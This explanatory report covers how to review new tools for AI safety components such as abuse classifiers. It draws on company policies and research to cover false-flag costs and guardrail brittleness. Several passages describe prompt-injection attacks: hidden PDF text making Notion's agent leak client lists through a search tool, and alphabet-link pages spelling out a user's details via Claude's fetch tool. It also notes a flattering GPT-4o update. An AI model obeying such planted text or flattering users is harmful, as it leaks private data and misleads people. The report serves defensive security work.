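The procedure Microsoft describes for vetting MCP servers for internal use combines many of these checks. The owner first declares what the server does. Reviewers compare the server with an approved contract, the agreed description of its tools and behaviour, and then test it as a client application would. The last column of the table is an inference about how each stage might apply to the invented lookup.

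| Stage | What Microsoft examines | Possible application to `get_account_history` |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's declaration | Tools and actions; data touched or exported; how callers authenticate; where the server runs and who is on call | One lookup, the fields it returns, the classifier's own identity and a named team |
| Static checks | Whether the server's manifest matches the contract; consent for actions with side effects; short-lived, narrow credentials; a list of software components; current dependencies; no credentials in the code | A credential that can read only the necessary fields, and no write function |
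| Behavioural tests | Whether tool descriptions match the contract on connection; resistance to injection and tool poisoning; consent before destructive actions; minimal sharing of context; traffic only to approved hosts; behaviour under load | Hostile text in the notes, empty and oversized records, and a slow database |
| Conditions for publication | Completed security, privacy and responsible AI reviews; operating instructions and on-call staff; a pinned registry entry | The same conditions, plus an updated risk profile |

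Comparing the live descriptions with the contract detects when a server offers different tools from those its owner declared, but it misses code changes that leave the descriptions unchanged. The network and injection tests might detect such changes, but only if they affect something the tests measure.

Consent is the hardest part to apply to safety components. Microsoft's clients ask the user before an agent writes, deletes or changes settings. A safety component may have no user to ask except the person it is investigating. If such a component gets a tool that suspends accounts, the operator would need a different control, such as requiring staff approval or allowing only actions that the operator can easily undo.

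Microsoft's account is undated, and some of what it describes is still a goal, such as logging every tool call from end to end. Microsoft reports faster reviews but doesn't say how many servers fail vetting, how many problems get past it, or whether tools for its own safety components follow this route. The account is therefore good evidence of what one large company considers worth checking, but only weak evidence of how well the checks work.

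### Is a read-only lookup harmless?

It is reasonable to treat read-only tools leniently, because a tool that cannot write cannot delete records or suspend an account by mistake. Anthropic says that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more widely than one that can write to a live system. But read-only tools still carry at least three risks in a safety component.

One risk is that the person under review may have written part of the record. A read-only credential stops the component from changing the support notes, but the person could still influence its verdict through what they wrote there.

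A query may also reveal an investigation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from five countries, warns people responding to network intrusions not to ping, look up or browse an attacker's infrastructure. This can alert the attacker, who may then hide the evidence or do more damage. The advice is for human investigators, but an automated component makes the same kind of request when it opens a suspect's web page.

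In 2022, Positive Security investigated leaks from the link-scanning service urlscan and showed how much such requests can reveal. Its researchers emailed a unique link to each of 23 people whose addresses had already appeared in scans. Nine of the links soon appeared as public scans, most almost immediately. In a second round, 12 of 24 did. The researchers could therefore tell whose email went through an automatic check. These figures do not show how common the problem was, because the researchers chose people who were already affected.

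Organisations connected security tools to urlscan to check links, and some of these tools submitted private links as public scans. These scans exposed password reset pages and an employee's work contract. GitHub had exposed the names of private repositories in the same way. One cause was an integration by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a default of "public" overrode the privacy settings customers had chosen.

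The Daily Swig's *Public listings have made sensitive data searchable due to misconfigured third-party services* reports that urlscan contacted heavy users of public scans and began reviewing third-party integrations. The case gives reviewers a reason to inspect a lookup tool's default settings, since a "read-only" label would not have revealed this default.

Broad read access also gathers sensitive data in one place. The six agencies warn that agentic systems attract attackers because they hold users' prompts, company records and secret keys together. A safety component may be especially attractive because it can combine private conversations with accusations, past violations and identity checks. Each lookup may copy part of a record into the component's logs, which more employees may be able to read than the original database. The reviewer should check who can read those logs and how long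 the operator keeps them.

How serious these risks are depends on the tool's design. An internal lookup that returns two fixed fields about one account reveals little to outsiders and gathers little data, although someone may still manipulate the fields. A tool that sends suspicious links to an outside company and returns free text carries all three risks. Read-only access can therefore justify a lighter review, but not skipping it.

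### Does the component decide better with the tool?

A security review cannot establish whether the component makes better decisions with the new tool, because its tests measure what attackers can do and many wrong verdicts involve no attacker. Suppose `get_account_history` passes every check, so nobody can tamper with its fields, no data leaks, and outages cause no unsafe approvals. The classifier might still give too much weight to a single old warning and block that user's harmless questions for years.

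To find such an error, the product review has to include a comparison of results with and without the lookup, using cases whose correct answers the operator already knows. The cases have to include ordinary users as well as abusers, because a tool that helps catch more abuse may also block more legitimate work.

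## What does a product review of a new tool examine?

A product review compares verdicts with and without the tool. It also examines delay, cost, and the effects on wrongly flagged users, appeals and the use of personal data. Researchers have tested how tools affect moderation systems, guardrails and agents. Most of the questions and tests below are inferred from that research and from general engineering practice, not from documented company procedure.

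### What is the tool for?

The reviewer first needs to know which decision the tool should improve. "Give the classifier more context" is too vague to test. For the hypothetical `get_account_history` lookup, the product team could say that the classifier wrongly flags security researchers who ask about malware, and that an account's age and confirmed violations should help it distinguish researchers from abusers. The reviewer can test that claim and ask whether a clearer policy prompt would achieve the same thing.

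Delay and money limit how often the component can use the tool. *Tool-MCoT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay for a small model that classifies hateful posts containing images. The model could call tools that read text in an image, describe the image and detect objects. When it used all three every time, it took 1.67 seconds per post and classified 65.5% of posts correctly. A version trained to call tools selectively took 0.86 seconds and classified 63.4% correctly, making about 80 more mistakes on the test set of 3,781 posts. An operator might accept those extra mistakes in a live chat, where users are waiting, but not in an overnight scan.

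The original model, without tools, took only 0.13 seconds and got 39.5% right. The difference is a poor measure of what the tools add, because the researchers also trained the model for the task. One trained version that did not write out its reasoning already reached 62.6%. Similarly, a product team that adds a lookup and rewrites the classifier's prompt in the same release can't tell which change helped.

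### A worked example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. A chat service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, violate its policy. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that violate the policy, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

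$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Per day | Without the lookup | With the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 92% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.4% |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 920 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,990 | 3,996 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 19% |

The classifier catches 20 more violations and wrongly flags 5,994 fewer harmless conversations, so most of the benefit goes to ordinary users. But about four in five flags are still wrong, which would make it hard for the operator to justify automatic suspensions based on a single flag.

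A test set with equal numbers of violations and harmless conversations would hide this. With the same recall and false-positive rates, precision on such a set would be 98.9% without the lookup and 99.6% with it. The reviewer should ask for precision at the service's actual rate of violations.

The operator can also compare the cost of the lookup with the work it saves. At a tenth of a cent each, a million lookups a day cost $1,000. If staff spend two minutes on every flag, the lookup saves them about 199 hours a day.

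These results assume that the lookup always works. Suppose it fails on 0.5% of conversations, which is 5,000 a day, about five of them violations. The operator has three main options:

- If the component fails closed, it holds all 5,000 conversations. Together with its ordinary mistakes, it then wrongly holds about 8,970 harmless conversations a day.
- If it fails open, it misses about five more violations a day.
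- If it falls back on the text alone, with the old error rates, it wrongly flags about 30 more conversations and misses about one more violation every ten days.

Failing closed removes most of the benefit to ordinary users. If the lookup fails at a rate of $q$, the component holds a share $q + (1-q)f$ of harmless conversations, where $f$ is the share it holds when the lookup works. Once $q$ passes about 0.6%, the component holds more harmless conversations than it did without the lookup.

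Failing open seems to do little harm by comparison, but the estimate of five holds only if failures and violations are unrelated. A failure rate of 0.5% could also mean one outage of about seven minutes, and an attacker who causes or notices the outage can send everything during it. Severity matters too, since five missed spam messages do far less harm than five missed threats of violence. If the text-only version still works, falling back on it is the best of the three options here.

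The example also shows a conflict with the security review. If the operator defends against prompt injection by allowing account history only to make the classifier stricter, the history cannot clear any of the 9,990 false flags. The operator would have to give up most of the lookup's benefit or accept that a false record might clear an abuser.

### Who receives the remaining false flags?

The average error rate can fall while the rate for some users rises. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of harmless conversations come from accounts with an old warning, and that half of the 3,996 false flags are on those conversations. The classifier would then wrongly flag 10% of these users' harmless conversations and about 0.2% of everyone else's. If false flags were previously spread evenly, both rates were 1%. The reviewer therefore needs separate error rates for different groups of users,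 especially those with unfavourable records in the new data.

The lookup can also repeat the classifier's mistakes. If a false flag enters the account history as a violation, the next lookup returns it as evidence, and the user becomes more likely to be falsely flagged again. Returning only violations that a person has confirmed weakens this loop, but does not remove it if that person sees the same misleading history.

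Fewer false flags should mean fewer appeals. If 5% of wrongly flagged conversations lead to an appeal, appeals fall from about 500 a day to 200. However, each appeal may be harder to decide. A user can dispute what a message meant, but may not know that an old warning affected the verdict. Whoever handles the appeal needs the exact record the lookup returned, because the account may have changed since. When an appeal succeeds, the operator has to correct that record as well as reverse the decision, or the next lookup may lead to the same mistake.

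The number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of errors, because some people leave the service without appealing and others never learn that a filter affected them. The reviewer should also have staff check a random sample of flags that nobody appealed.

### Where privacy and responsible AI reviews overlap

An operator may have told customers that it keeps support notes to answer their questions. Using those notes to decide whether someone is abusing the service is a new purpose, even if no data leaves the company and every credential is secure. The reviewer should compare each field the tool looks up with what the operator has told customers about their data. Notes about a customer's illness or debts could raise a problem even where the account's creation date may not.

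Microsoft lists security, privacy and responsible AI reviews separately in its conditions for MCP servers, but does not explain what each covers or where a decision about product quality belongs.

For a safety component, the reviews would overlap because one field, such as the support notes, can raise several concerns. A security reviewer would ask who can write in the notes. A privacy reviewer would want to know whether the operator told customers about this use. Responsible AI reviewers usually consider fairness, so they might check whether the notes make the classifier harsher towards people who write in a second language. The product reviewer would test whether the notes improve the classifier's verdicts. If they don't, the operator can drop the field and avoid the other questions.

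One reason to keep the product and privacy decisions separate is that, in a single review, an increase in accuracy could outweigh a broken promise about data, especially if the product team leads the review. A privacy reviewer with a separate veto can reject a tool even if it works well.

Reviewers may also learn little about one use of a tool from its approval for another. Microsoft describes a support team that needed an agent to retrieve case histories. The team picked an approved connector and released a first version before lunch, without filing a ticket. If an abuse classifier used the same connector, the earlier approval would not show whether case histories improve the classifier's verdicts or whether customers would expect the histories to be used that way.

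### Does extra context make a model less cautious?

Several experiments suggest that giving a model more information can weaken its safety behaviour even when nobody attacks it. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five language models with agents that used the same models but could also retrieve pages from Wikipedia or the open web. Retrieval improved answers to factual questions, with one model's average score on Wikipedia questions rising from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

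The agents also refused fewer harmful requests. On one set of such requests, the models refused 95% to 98% without retrieval but 68% to 86% with Wikipedia. In a closer study of one model, a single retrieved document caused most of the change, and more accurate searches did not restore the earlier refusal rate. On the same set of requests, instructions to consider safety made four of the Wikipedia agents refuse more often, but the refusal rate of the agent based on GPT-4o mini fell from 85% to 76%.

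The agents and the models without retrieval received different instructions, so the documents may not have caused the whole effect. An instruction to search and summarise could make a model more likely to answer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated these causes more carefully in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They gave eight open models 320 kinds of harmful request and varied how a stored web page reached the model. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

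| What the model received | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| A related page, fetched with a tool before the harmful request arrived | 2.44 |
| A related page, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| A related page, fetched with a tool after the harmful request arrived | 2.66 |
| An unrelated page, fetched with a tool after the harmful request arrived | 1.72 |

Most of the increase came from the related text, and a smaller part from fetching it in response to the request. Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised the average score to 2.25. Nawal and colleagues suggest that such pages activate what the model already knows about the subject. In their examples, the harmful details often did not appear on the page.

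The follow-up supports the direction of the earlier result, but the size of the effect varied widely between models. With the warning pages, scores rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. All of these models predate the current generation, so the figures are a reason to test a new component but don't predict how it will behave.

They also concern models that might carry out a harmful request, whereas a safety component judges whether a request is harmful. A model that becomes more willing to answer doesn't necessarily become worse at recognising abuse. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on safety components. In that study, five guardrail models judged 6,795 harmful requests, each first on its own and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages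 didn't change the correct verdict.

The guardrails changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the requests, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the model. About 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful requests that the guardrails missed rose by about seven percentage points. Guardrails that judged a model's answer as well as the request changed 8.4% of their verdicts. In a hand-checked sample of 150 of those changes, 64% made the verdict wrong.

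With harmless requests, the passages mostly helped. The guardrails changed about 14% of their verdicts, but only a third of these changes were for the worse, and false alarms fell, probably because neutral, informative text makes the whole input look safer.

This pattern could mislead a product reviewer, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. A tool that makes the classifier more lenient leads to fewer flags and complaints, which looks like an improvement. In the invented example, a seven-point fall in recall would let through about 70 more violations a day, and users would be unlikely to report most of them. The reviewer therefore needs results on a set of known violations as well as figures from live traffic.

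The experiment does not show that a useful lookup would have the same effect, because the Wikipedia passages were irrelevant to the verdict, while an account's history may be a good reason to change it. Unrelated passages also changed the guardrails' verdicts, whereas unrelated pages did not increase agents' harmful answers in Nawal and colleagues' test. Two of the five guardrails changed more of their verdicts on harmful requests with unrelated passages than with related ones. Filtering out irrelevant results may therefore protect a safety component less than it protects an agent.

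Nawal and colleagues also tested how much retrieved text affected the decisions of one guardrail, Llama Guard 3. It flagged 86.1% of cases when it received a harmful request with a related page. When the researchers replaced the request with a neutral one to summarise the page, it flagged 35.0%. Some of that fall is reasonable, since summarising a page about a crime is often harmless. But the result suggests the guardrail relied heavily on the request, which is a problem if the operator adds a lookup for cases where the message looks innocent and only the retrieved record suggests abuse.

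### Do lookups improve moderation?

Giving moderation systems more information produced small or uneven gains in experiments. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, includes a test of one model with and without web search, which can help with new slang or recent events. Search raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.72 to 0.75. The share of harmless posts it correctly left alone rose from 95% to 96%, but with only 420 such posts, one percentage point is about four posts. The researchers advised leaving search off in large, real-time systems because of the added cost and delay.

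*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from giving one model past cases for comparison. The model generally became better at ranking harmful posts above harmless ones, but on one dataset its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.5%. Accuracy can fall even as ranking improves if the score threshold for flagging a post is no longer suitable. The reviewer should therefore check whether the product team reset the threshold after adding the tool.

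A tool may also help one model and hinder another. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a small test in which four models estimated statistics with and without web search. Search made the estimates worse overall. Only the weakest model seemed to benefit, and its gain was not statistically significant. The task was very different from moderation, but the result is a reason to repeat the comparison when an operator replaces the model behind a safety component, because a lookup the old model needed may only distract the new one.

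### What happens when existing tools change?

A new tool often replaces or overlaps with an old one. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Δτ-Bench*, studied this with 1,588 tasks in 42 domains and six successive versions of the available tools. Between versions, they renamed functions, split one function into several or merged several into one. They kept some old tools alongside their replacements and removed others. The agents could still do everything they could before, but often had to do it differently.

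The best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 42.3% of the tasks. This figure reflects how hard the tasks were and how hard it was to find the right tools, so it does not measure how much harm the changes to the tools did. Reviewers can learn more from a test of written guidance that agents had built up from experience. Four automated methods of producing this guidance all helped with the first version of the tools, but by the third version, agents using one of the methods completed fewer tasks than agents with no guidance.

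Updating the guidance helped modestly. With one model, agents completed 33.9% of tasks when the researchers left the guidance unchanged and 36.8% when they revised it as the tools changed. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 39.6% and 40.8%, and rewriting the guidance from scratch gave 39.0%. Qiao and colleagues designed the successful updating method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

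A safety component with one or two lookups does not have to search a large catalogue, so most of the benchmark's difficulty may not apply to it. But its prompt may contain instructions and examples written for an earlier version of a tool. If `get_account_history` now returns "confirmed violations" instead of "reports", an old instruction to treat two entries as suspicious no longer means the same thing. Reviewers should test the tool and its instructions together. They should also check whether the operator can remove the old tool, since agents in the benchmark did better when the researchers removed irrelevant and outdated tools.

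### Testing before and after release

The most direct test runs the same cases with and without the tool and keeps the model, prompt and policy otherwise the same. The reviewer should see every verdict that changed, for better or worse, because gains and losses offset each other in the total. Suppose a lookup tool corrects a classifier's verdict on 6% of known violations and makes it wrong on another 4%. Recall rises by two percentage points, but that figure doesn't show the new misses. The test needs about 2,000 known violations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

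In a third version of the test, the tool can return an empty or irrelevant record. If verdicts change as much with this record as with the real one, the presence of extra text is affecting the classifier more than the information in it. The product team could also compare a lookup that the model chooses to make with one that the application always makes beforehand, since the timing of a fetch affected the agents that Nawal and colleagues tested.

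Testers who replay an old conversation need the account history as it stood at the time. If they replay a conversation from March with today's history, that history may include the violation that staff confirmed after the conversation. The classifier would then appear to predict a violation that was already in its input. The operator has to reconstruct the earlier histories or start saving records before the test begins.

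The test should also access the model the same way the product does. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared models' answers to questions from SafetyBench, a safety benchmark, through a chat website and a programming interface. Without search, answers through the programming interface were more accurate. With search, accuracy fell on both, and the chat website was more accurate, at 84.4% against 80.6%. A result from a developer's test script may therefore not hold in the finished product.

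Tests on stored cases cannot show how the tool performs on live traffic. In silent parallel running, the old version keeps making the decisions while a copy with the new tool judges the same conversations and only records its verdicts. Staff then examine the disagreements, along with a sample of cases where both versions agreed, because both may be wrong. The trial also measures the real delay, cost and failure rate. Because the copy makes real lookups, private data may still reach an outside service, so the security and privacy reviews have to come first. If the tool can change data, the trial needs a substitute that changes nothing.

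To see how people react to the new verdicts, which silent running does not show, the operator can release the tool to a small share of accounts and compare them with the rest. In the invented example, a release to 1% of accounts covers about 10,000 conversations a day. False flags would fall from about 100 a day to 40, which the operator would soon notice. But the group would contain only about ten violations a day, far too few to distinguish a recall of 90% from one of 92%. The operator can therefore use a staged release to detect harm to ordinary users quickly, but still has to rely mainly on known cases for evidence about missed abuse.

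Before the release, the reviewer and the product team should agree on which test results would stop it. In the example, one limit could be a lookup failure rate of 0.6% if the component fails closed. The operator also needs a way to reverse the release, because harm can appear even after good test results, as it did with the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Microsoft has switches that can cut off an MCP server at either the application or the gateway, and it can block destructive actions while still allowing reads. Such a switch could be dangerous in a safety component that fails closed, because cutting off the lookup would make every call fail and the component would hold all million conversations. The switch therefore has to restore the text-only version, including its old prompt and threshold. The operator should practise this before release and then check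 what the tool leaves behind, since false flags remain in account histories after the lookup is removed.

### The two reviews compared

This comparison is an inference from the published guidance and experiments.

| | Security review | Product review |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What could an attacker gain through the tool, and what would stop them? | Does the component make better decisions with the tool, and what does that cost users and the operator? |
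| Evidence | A threat model, checks of credentials and network access, injection tests, and forced failures | The same cases with and without the tool, silent parallel running, error rates for groups of users, appeals, delay and cost |
| Failure it typically misses | An old warning leads to repeated false flags, although nobody has attacked the component | A planted note clears one abuser's account without affecting the average results |
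| Grounds for refusal | An attacker can influence a harmful action and no reliable control stops it, or the tool has more access than it needs | The tool brings no measurable benefit, harms one group of users too much, uses data in a way the operator has not disclosed, or has no tested fallback |

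## Which tool changes need security review, product review or both?

Security reviews and product reviews miss different failures, so an organisation needs a rule for which of them a change requires. Several companies publish rules that sort agents' tools, or changes to agents, by risk, but these rules do not cover which of the two reviews is needed or treat safety components separately. Everything below about which review a safety component's tool needs, including the decision procedure and its six cases, is therefore inferred from general rules.

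### How companies sort tools and changes

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* divides changes to an agent into three tiers. Riskier changes need approval from more people.

| Tier | Changes | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor prompt wording, logging settings, and similar edits that cannot materially alter behaviour | Automated checks only |
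| 2, medium risk | New tool integrations, changes to a prompt's structure, changes to model parameters | Automated checks and peer review |
| 3, high risk | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model, guardrail modifications | Automated checks and several approvers, including a technical lead and a business owner |

The automated checks run first, so people don't review changes that fail them. They include security scans, performance benchmarks and regression tests, which rerun old cases to see whether behaviour has changed. The tier determines how many people must approve a change, but not what they should examine. AWS doesn't name a security reviewer among the Tier 3 approvers. It also doesn't define a "category" of tool, so an operator must decide whether a second database lookup belongs to an existing category or starts a new one.

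Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* advises organisations to classify MCP servers by the data they access, the actions they can perform and whether they call external systems. For example, a server that reads calendar metadata carries much less risk than one that sends email on a user's behalf.

Further checks depend on who built the server. A third-party server needs a vendor risk assessment, and an in-house server needs code and architecture reviews. Microsoft has tested the servers in its catalogue for accuracy, latency and reliability. Those results would help a product reviewer but show little about what an attacker could do. A catalogue server can go into use without a security review unless the organisation requires one.

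Microsoft recommends granting permissions to each agent separately, so an account lookup tool approved for a customer support agent would still need approval before an abuse classifier could use it.

GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of the company's software development platform, sorts tools by whether they read, write or delete. By default, read tools run silently, while write and delete tools need the user's approval. Administrators can change the setting for each tool or hide the tool from the agent.

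GitLab applies these categories when an agent calls a tool, not when an organisation decides whether to release the tool. They would be a poor way to choose which reviews a tool needs, because a read-only tool can still expose a safety component to an attacker's text or reveal an investigation.

By default, GitLab also gives an agent no tools when the service that applies the rules has a persistent error. For an ordinary agent, this is failing closed, but a safety component such as an abuse classifier might continue to issue verdicts without its lookups.

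An organisation can also require several reviews of every server. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026), Pinterest requires each MCP server, except one-off experiments, to have an owning team and an entry in an internal registry. Before production use, the server needs approved security and legal or privacy reviews, plus a generative AI review where applicable. This policy avoids arguments about which new servers are risky enough to review, but it is harder to apply when a server that has already passed gets a new credential or a reworded description.

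### Which AWS tier fits a safety component's tool?

Adding a tool to a safety component fits two of AWS's risk tiers. It is a new tool integration, which is medium risk, and a guardrail modification, which is high risk. AWS does not say which tier applies in such cases.

The higher tier seems better because a safety component's verdicts determine what other parts of the product may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends estimating an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision. For a reviewing agent whose verdicts nobody checks, this effect includes the most harmful action it could wrongly approve. The higher tier also brings in a business owner, who may be better placed than a fellow engineer to judge how more false flags would affect users.

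However, the higher tier can delay urgent fixes. Suppose abusers discover on a Friday evening that a classifier misses malware hidden behind shortened links, and an engineer has a tool that reveals where the links lead. If the business owner is away until Monday, users remain exposed all weekend. AWS itself warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. If they do so regularly, the higher tier could result in less review than the medium tier.

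An operator can shorten the delay without lowering the tier. AWS recommends passing a higher-risk change to a backup approver when the first one doesn't respond, and automatically approving a change after a timeout only if it is low-risk. Many urgent fixes need no new tool. In the example, the operator could hold all messages with shortened links until reviewers have examined the tool.

If a new tool is the only way to solve the problem, one approver could allow it for three days with a read-only credential, provided its results can only make the component stricter. The full review would have to finish before the permission expired. The component would still block some harmless messages in the meantime, so this route suits serious harms better than spam.

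A more basic objection is that almost any change to a safety component is a guardrail modification. If all of them go to the highest tier, the tiers no longer distinguish a tool that looks up an account's age from one that suspends accounts. AWS warns against using one process for every change regardless of risk. The operator therefore needs a second test to decide what the approvers examine and how closely.

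### The lethal trifecta

OpenAI advises organisations to review each capability both alone and in combination. The best-known test for combinations comes from Willison (2025), who argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally.

In the text, the attacker tells the model to fetch something private and then include it in a request to an address the attacker controls. Every tool works as designed. Removing any one of the three properties prevents the theft.

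Many tools that weren't built to communicate externally can still do so. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image. A September 2025 post in a collection by Willison (2026) describes an attack, reported by Abi Raghuram, on the AI agents in Notion, a workplace app. Hidden text in a PDF told the agent to put a list of clients into a web address and submit it to the search tool, which accepted addresses as well as search terms. The search would have sent the list to the attacker's server. A rule that sorted tools by whether they read, write or delete data would have put the search tool in the safest category.

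The trifecta's main weakness is that it covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers*. For example, text that causes an abuse classifier to clear an abuser does harm without sending any data out.

Willison doubts that a good filter could make the combination safe, because attackers can keep trying until they find a case it misses. He later found support in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of them. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every attack in a fixed set but only 29% of the adaptive ones. A tool's success against a fixed list of injections is therefore a poor reason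 to skip its security review.

Newer models may have weakened the case for the trifecta. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, and Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar suggested that the company could have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack he thought might still work. A software package includes what looks like an ordinary setup instruction to download some model files before running its tests, but the download program steals data.

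The 720 attempts also came from only 72 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and no successes in 72 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The result is encouraging for Claude's coding agent, but it is weak evidence about an abuse classifier that runs on another model and whose users can try repeatedly.

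### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harmful actions. It advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

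An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the operator needs another reliable way to validate them. Starting a new session can also help because it clears any hostile text from the model's context.

Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads web pages and has a customer's private details, so it has A and B. To limit C, the assistant asks the customer to confirm every booking and cannot open web addresses it has constructed itself. An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might browse the internet, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A safety component could use the same sequence to check a link with an outside service before reading any private records.

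Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change state may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but the result then depends on which systems the operator considers sensitive.

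A stricter test avoids that problem. According to ai-era's *Lethal Bifecta*, Andrew Bullen, who leads AI security at the payments company Stripe, argued in March 2026 that untrusted content and a sensitive action are enough for an attacker to cause harm. Bullen's *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* also describes labelling tools so that automated checks can enforce security rules when engineers submit code. With correct labels, such checks could find a dangerous combination even if no reviewer remembered the older tool.

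A safety component that reads users' messages always has property A, so under Meta's rule it can have B or C, but not both unless someone supervises it. ai-era's *Lethal Trifecta* reports Stripe's view that external communication is the only one of Willison's three properties that a company can feasibly remove. That seems right for many safety components too, since they have to read untrusted text and often need private records to judge it.

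A component that judges millions of messages is difficult to supervise. Meta is researching whether oversight agents could eventually take over approvals from people. That would not solve the problem for a safety component with all three properties, because the component would itself be an oversight agent that needed oversight.

Following the Rule of Two does not remove the need for security review. Meta presents the rule as protection against the worst results of prompt injection, not lesser ones such as misinformation in an agent's response. But a safety component's response is its verdict, so a false response may be what the attacker wants. A classifier that can read support notes but cannot act on other systems can satisfy the rule and still clear an abuser because of a planted note.

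### A decision procedure for safety components

The following procedure combines these rules. It is an untested inference, not any company's documented practice.

1. Describe the component as it would be after the change, including every tool, credential and network connection it would then have.
2. Ask whether the change could affect what the model reads, what the component can reach or do, or what it depends on. If not, automated checks are enough.
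3. Require a security review if the change adds content that outsiders can influence, gives access to more data or another system, lets the component act or send information out, or changes who controls a tool's code or description.
4. Require a product review if the change could alter verdicts, speed or cost when everything works as designed, or if it uses personal data for a new purpose.
5. Check the combination. If the component would have private data or access to a sensitive system, and could also change that system or communicate externally, redesign it or require a person to approve its actions.
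6. Treat "we don't know" as a yes, and record the answers in the risk profile.

When step 5 is applied to a safety component, "private data" means data that the person under review cannot already see. Otherwise, that person's own conversation would count, and every classifier would have property B. An ordinary verdict does not count as an action in this step, because every safety component issues verdicts. Step 3 covers the risk that someone influences the verdict.

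The security review can be short if a tool returns only fixed fields from the operator's own systems and cannot change anything or contact anyone. The reviewer then needs to check only the credential, the fields and what happens when a call fails.

### Six changes to one component

Suppose a chat service has a component with no tools that reads messages flagged as possible abuse. It clears each message, holds it or passes it to staff. Each of the first four changes below starts from that version. The last two assume the component already has the account-age lookup.

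| Change | Security review | Product review |
|---|---|---|
| Account-age lookup | Short | Yes |
| Full message history | Yes | Yes |
| External link-reputation API | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that suspends accounts | Yes, with a person approving each suspension | Yes |
| Reworded description of an existing tool | Only if an outsider controls the description | Yes, mainly by repeating known cases |
| Wider credential behind an unchanged tool | Yes | Only if the tool's results could change |

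The account-age lookup returns one number from the operator's database. A user cannot put instructions in that number, and the tool cannot send anything out. The security reviewer confirms that the credential reads only creation dates and that the application, not the model, chooses the account. An abuser can still buy an old account, so age alone should not clear a message. The product review has more to examine, because the lookup could make the component harsher towards everyone who joined recently. Measuring error rates separately for new and old accounts would show whether it does.

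Message history adds much more private data, including what other people wrote to the user. It also gives an attacker more places to plant instructions. The component would then have properties A and B, which the Rule of Two permits only if it cannot communicate externally. That condition is easy to miss, for example when the component writes users an explanation of why it held their messages. An injection could make it include somebody else's private message in the explanation. Limiting the component to a fixed list of reasons would make this much harder.

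The product reviewer has to find out whether the history improves verdicts enough to justify its cost and the new use of private messages. If a flagged conversation averages 500 tokens and the history adds 10,000, the model reads 21 times as much text per case. A shorter history, or a count of earlier confirmed violations, might provide most of the benefit.

The link-reputation API checks whether a link is known to be dangerous. It only reads, but it sends information to another company, so under Microsoft's criteria it counts as an external call and the provider needs a vendor risk assessment. The reviewer should also find out whether the model writes the address to be checked. If it does, an injection could make it add private data to the address, as in the Notion attack. The data would reach the provider, and also the attacker if the provider then visited the address.

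Restricting the model to existing links may not be enough. A July 2026 post by Willison describes how Ayush Paul got around such a restriction in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could open addresses supplied by the user, returned by a search or linked from pages it had already fetched. Paul's site had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and hidden instructions told Claude to spell out the user's details by choosing links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the flaw. For the reputation check, the application should therefore copy every link directly from the flagged message, without letting the model choose among them.

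The product reviewer would test how often the service recognises new malicious links, how often it mislabels safe ones, and how long it takes. If the service rates unknown links as safe, the component could clear a message it would otherwise have held.

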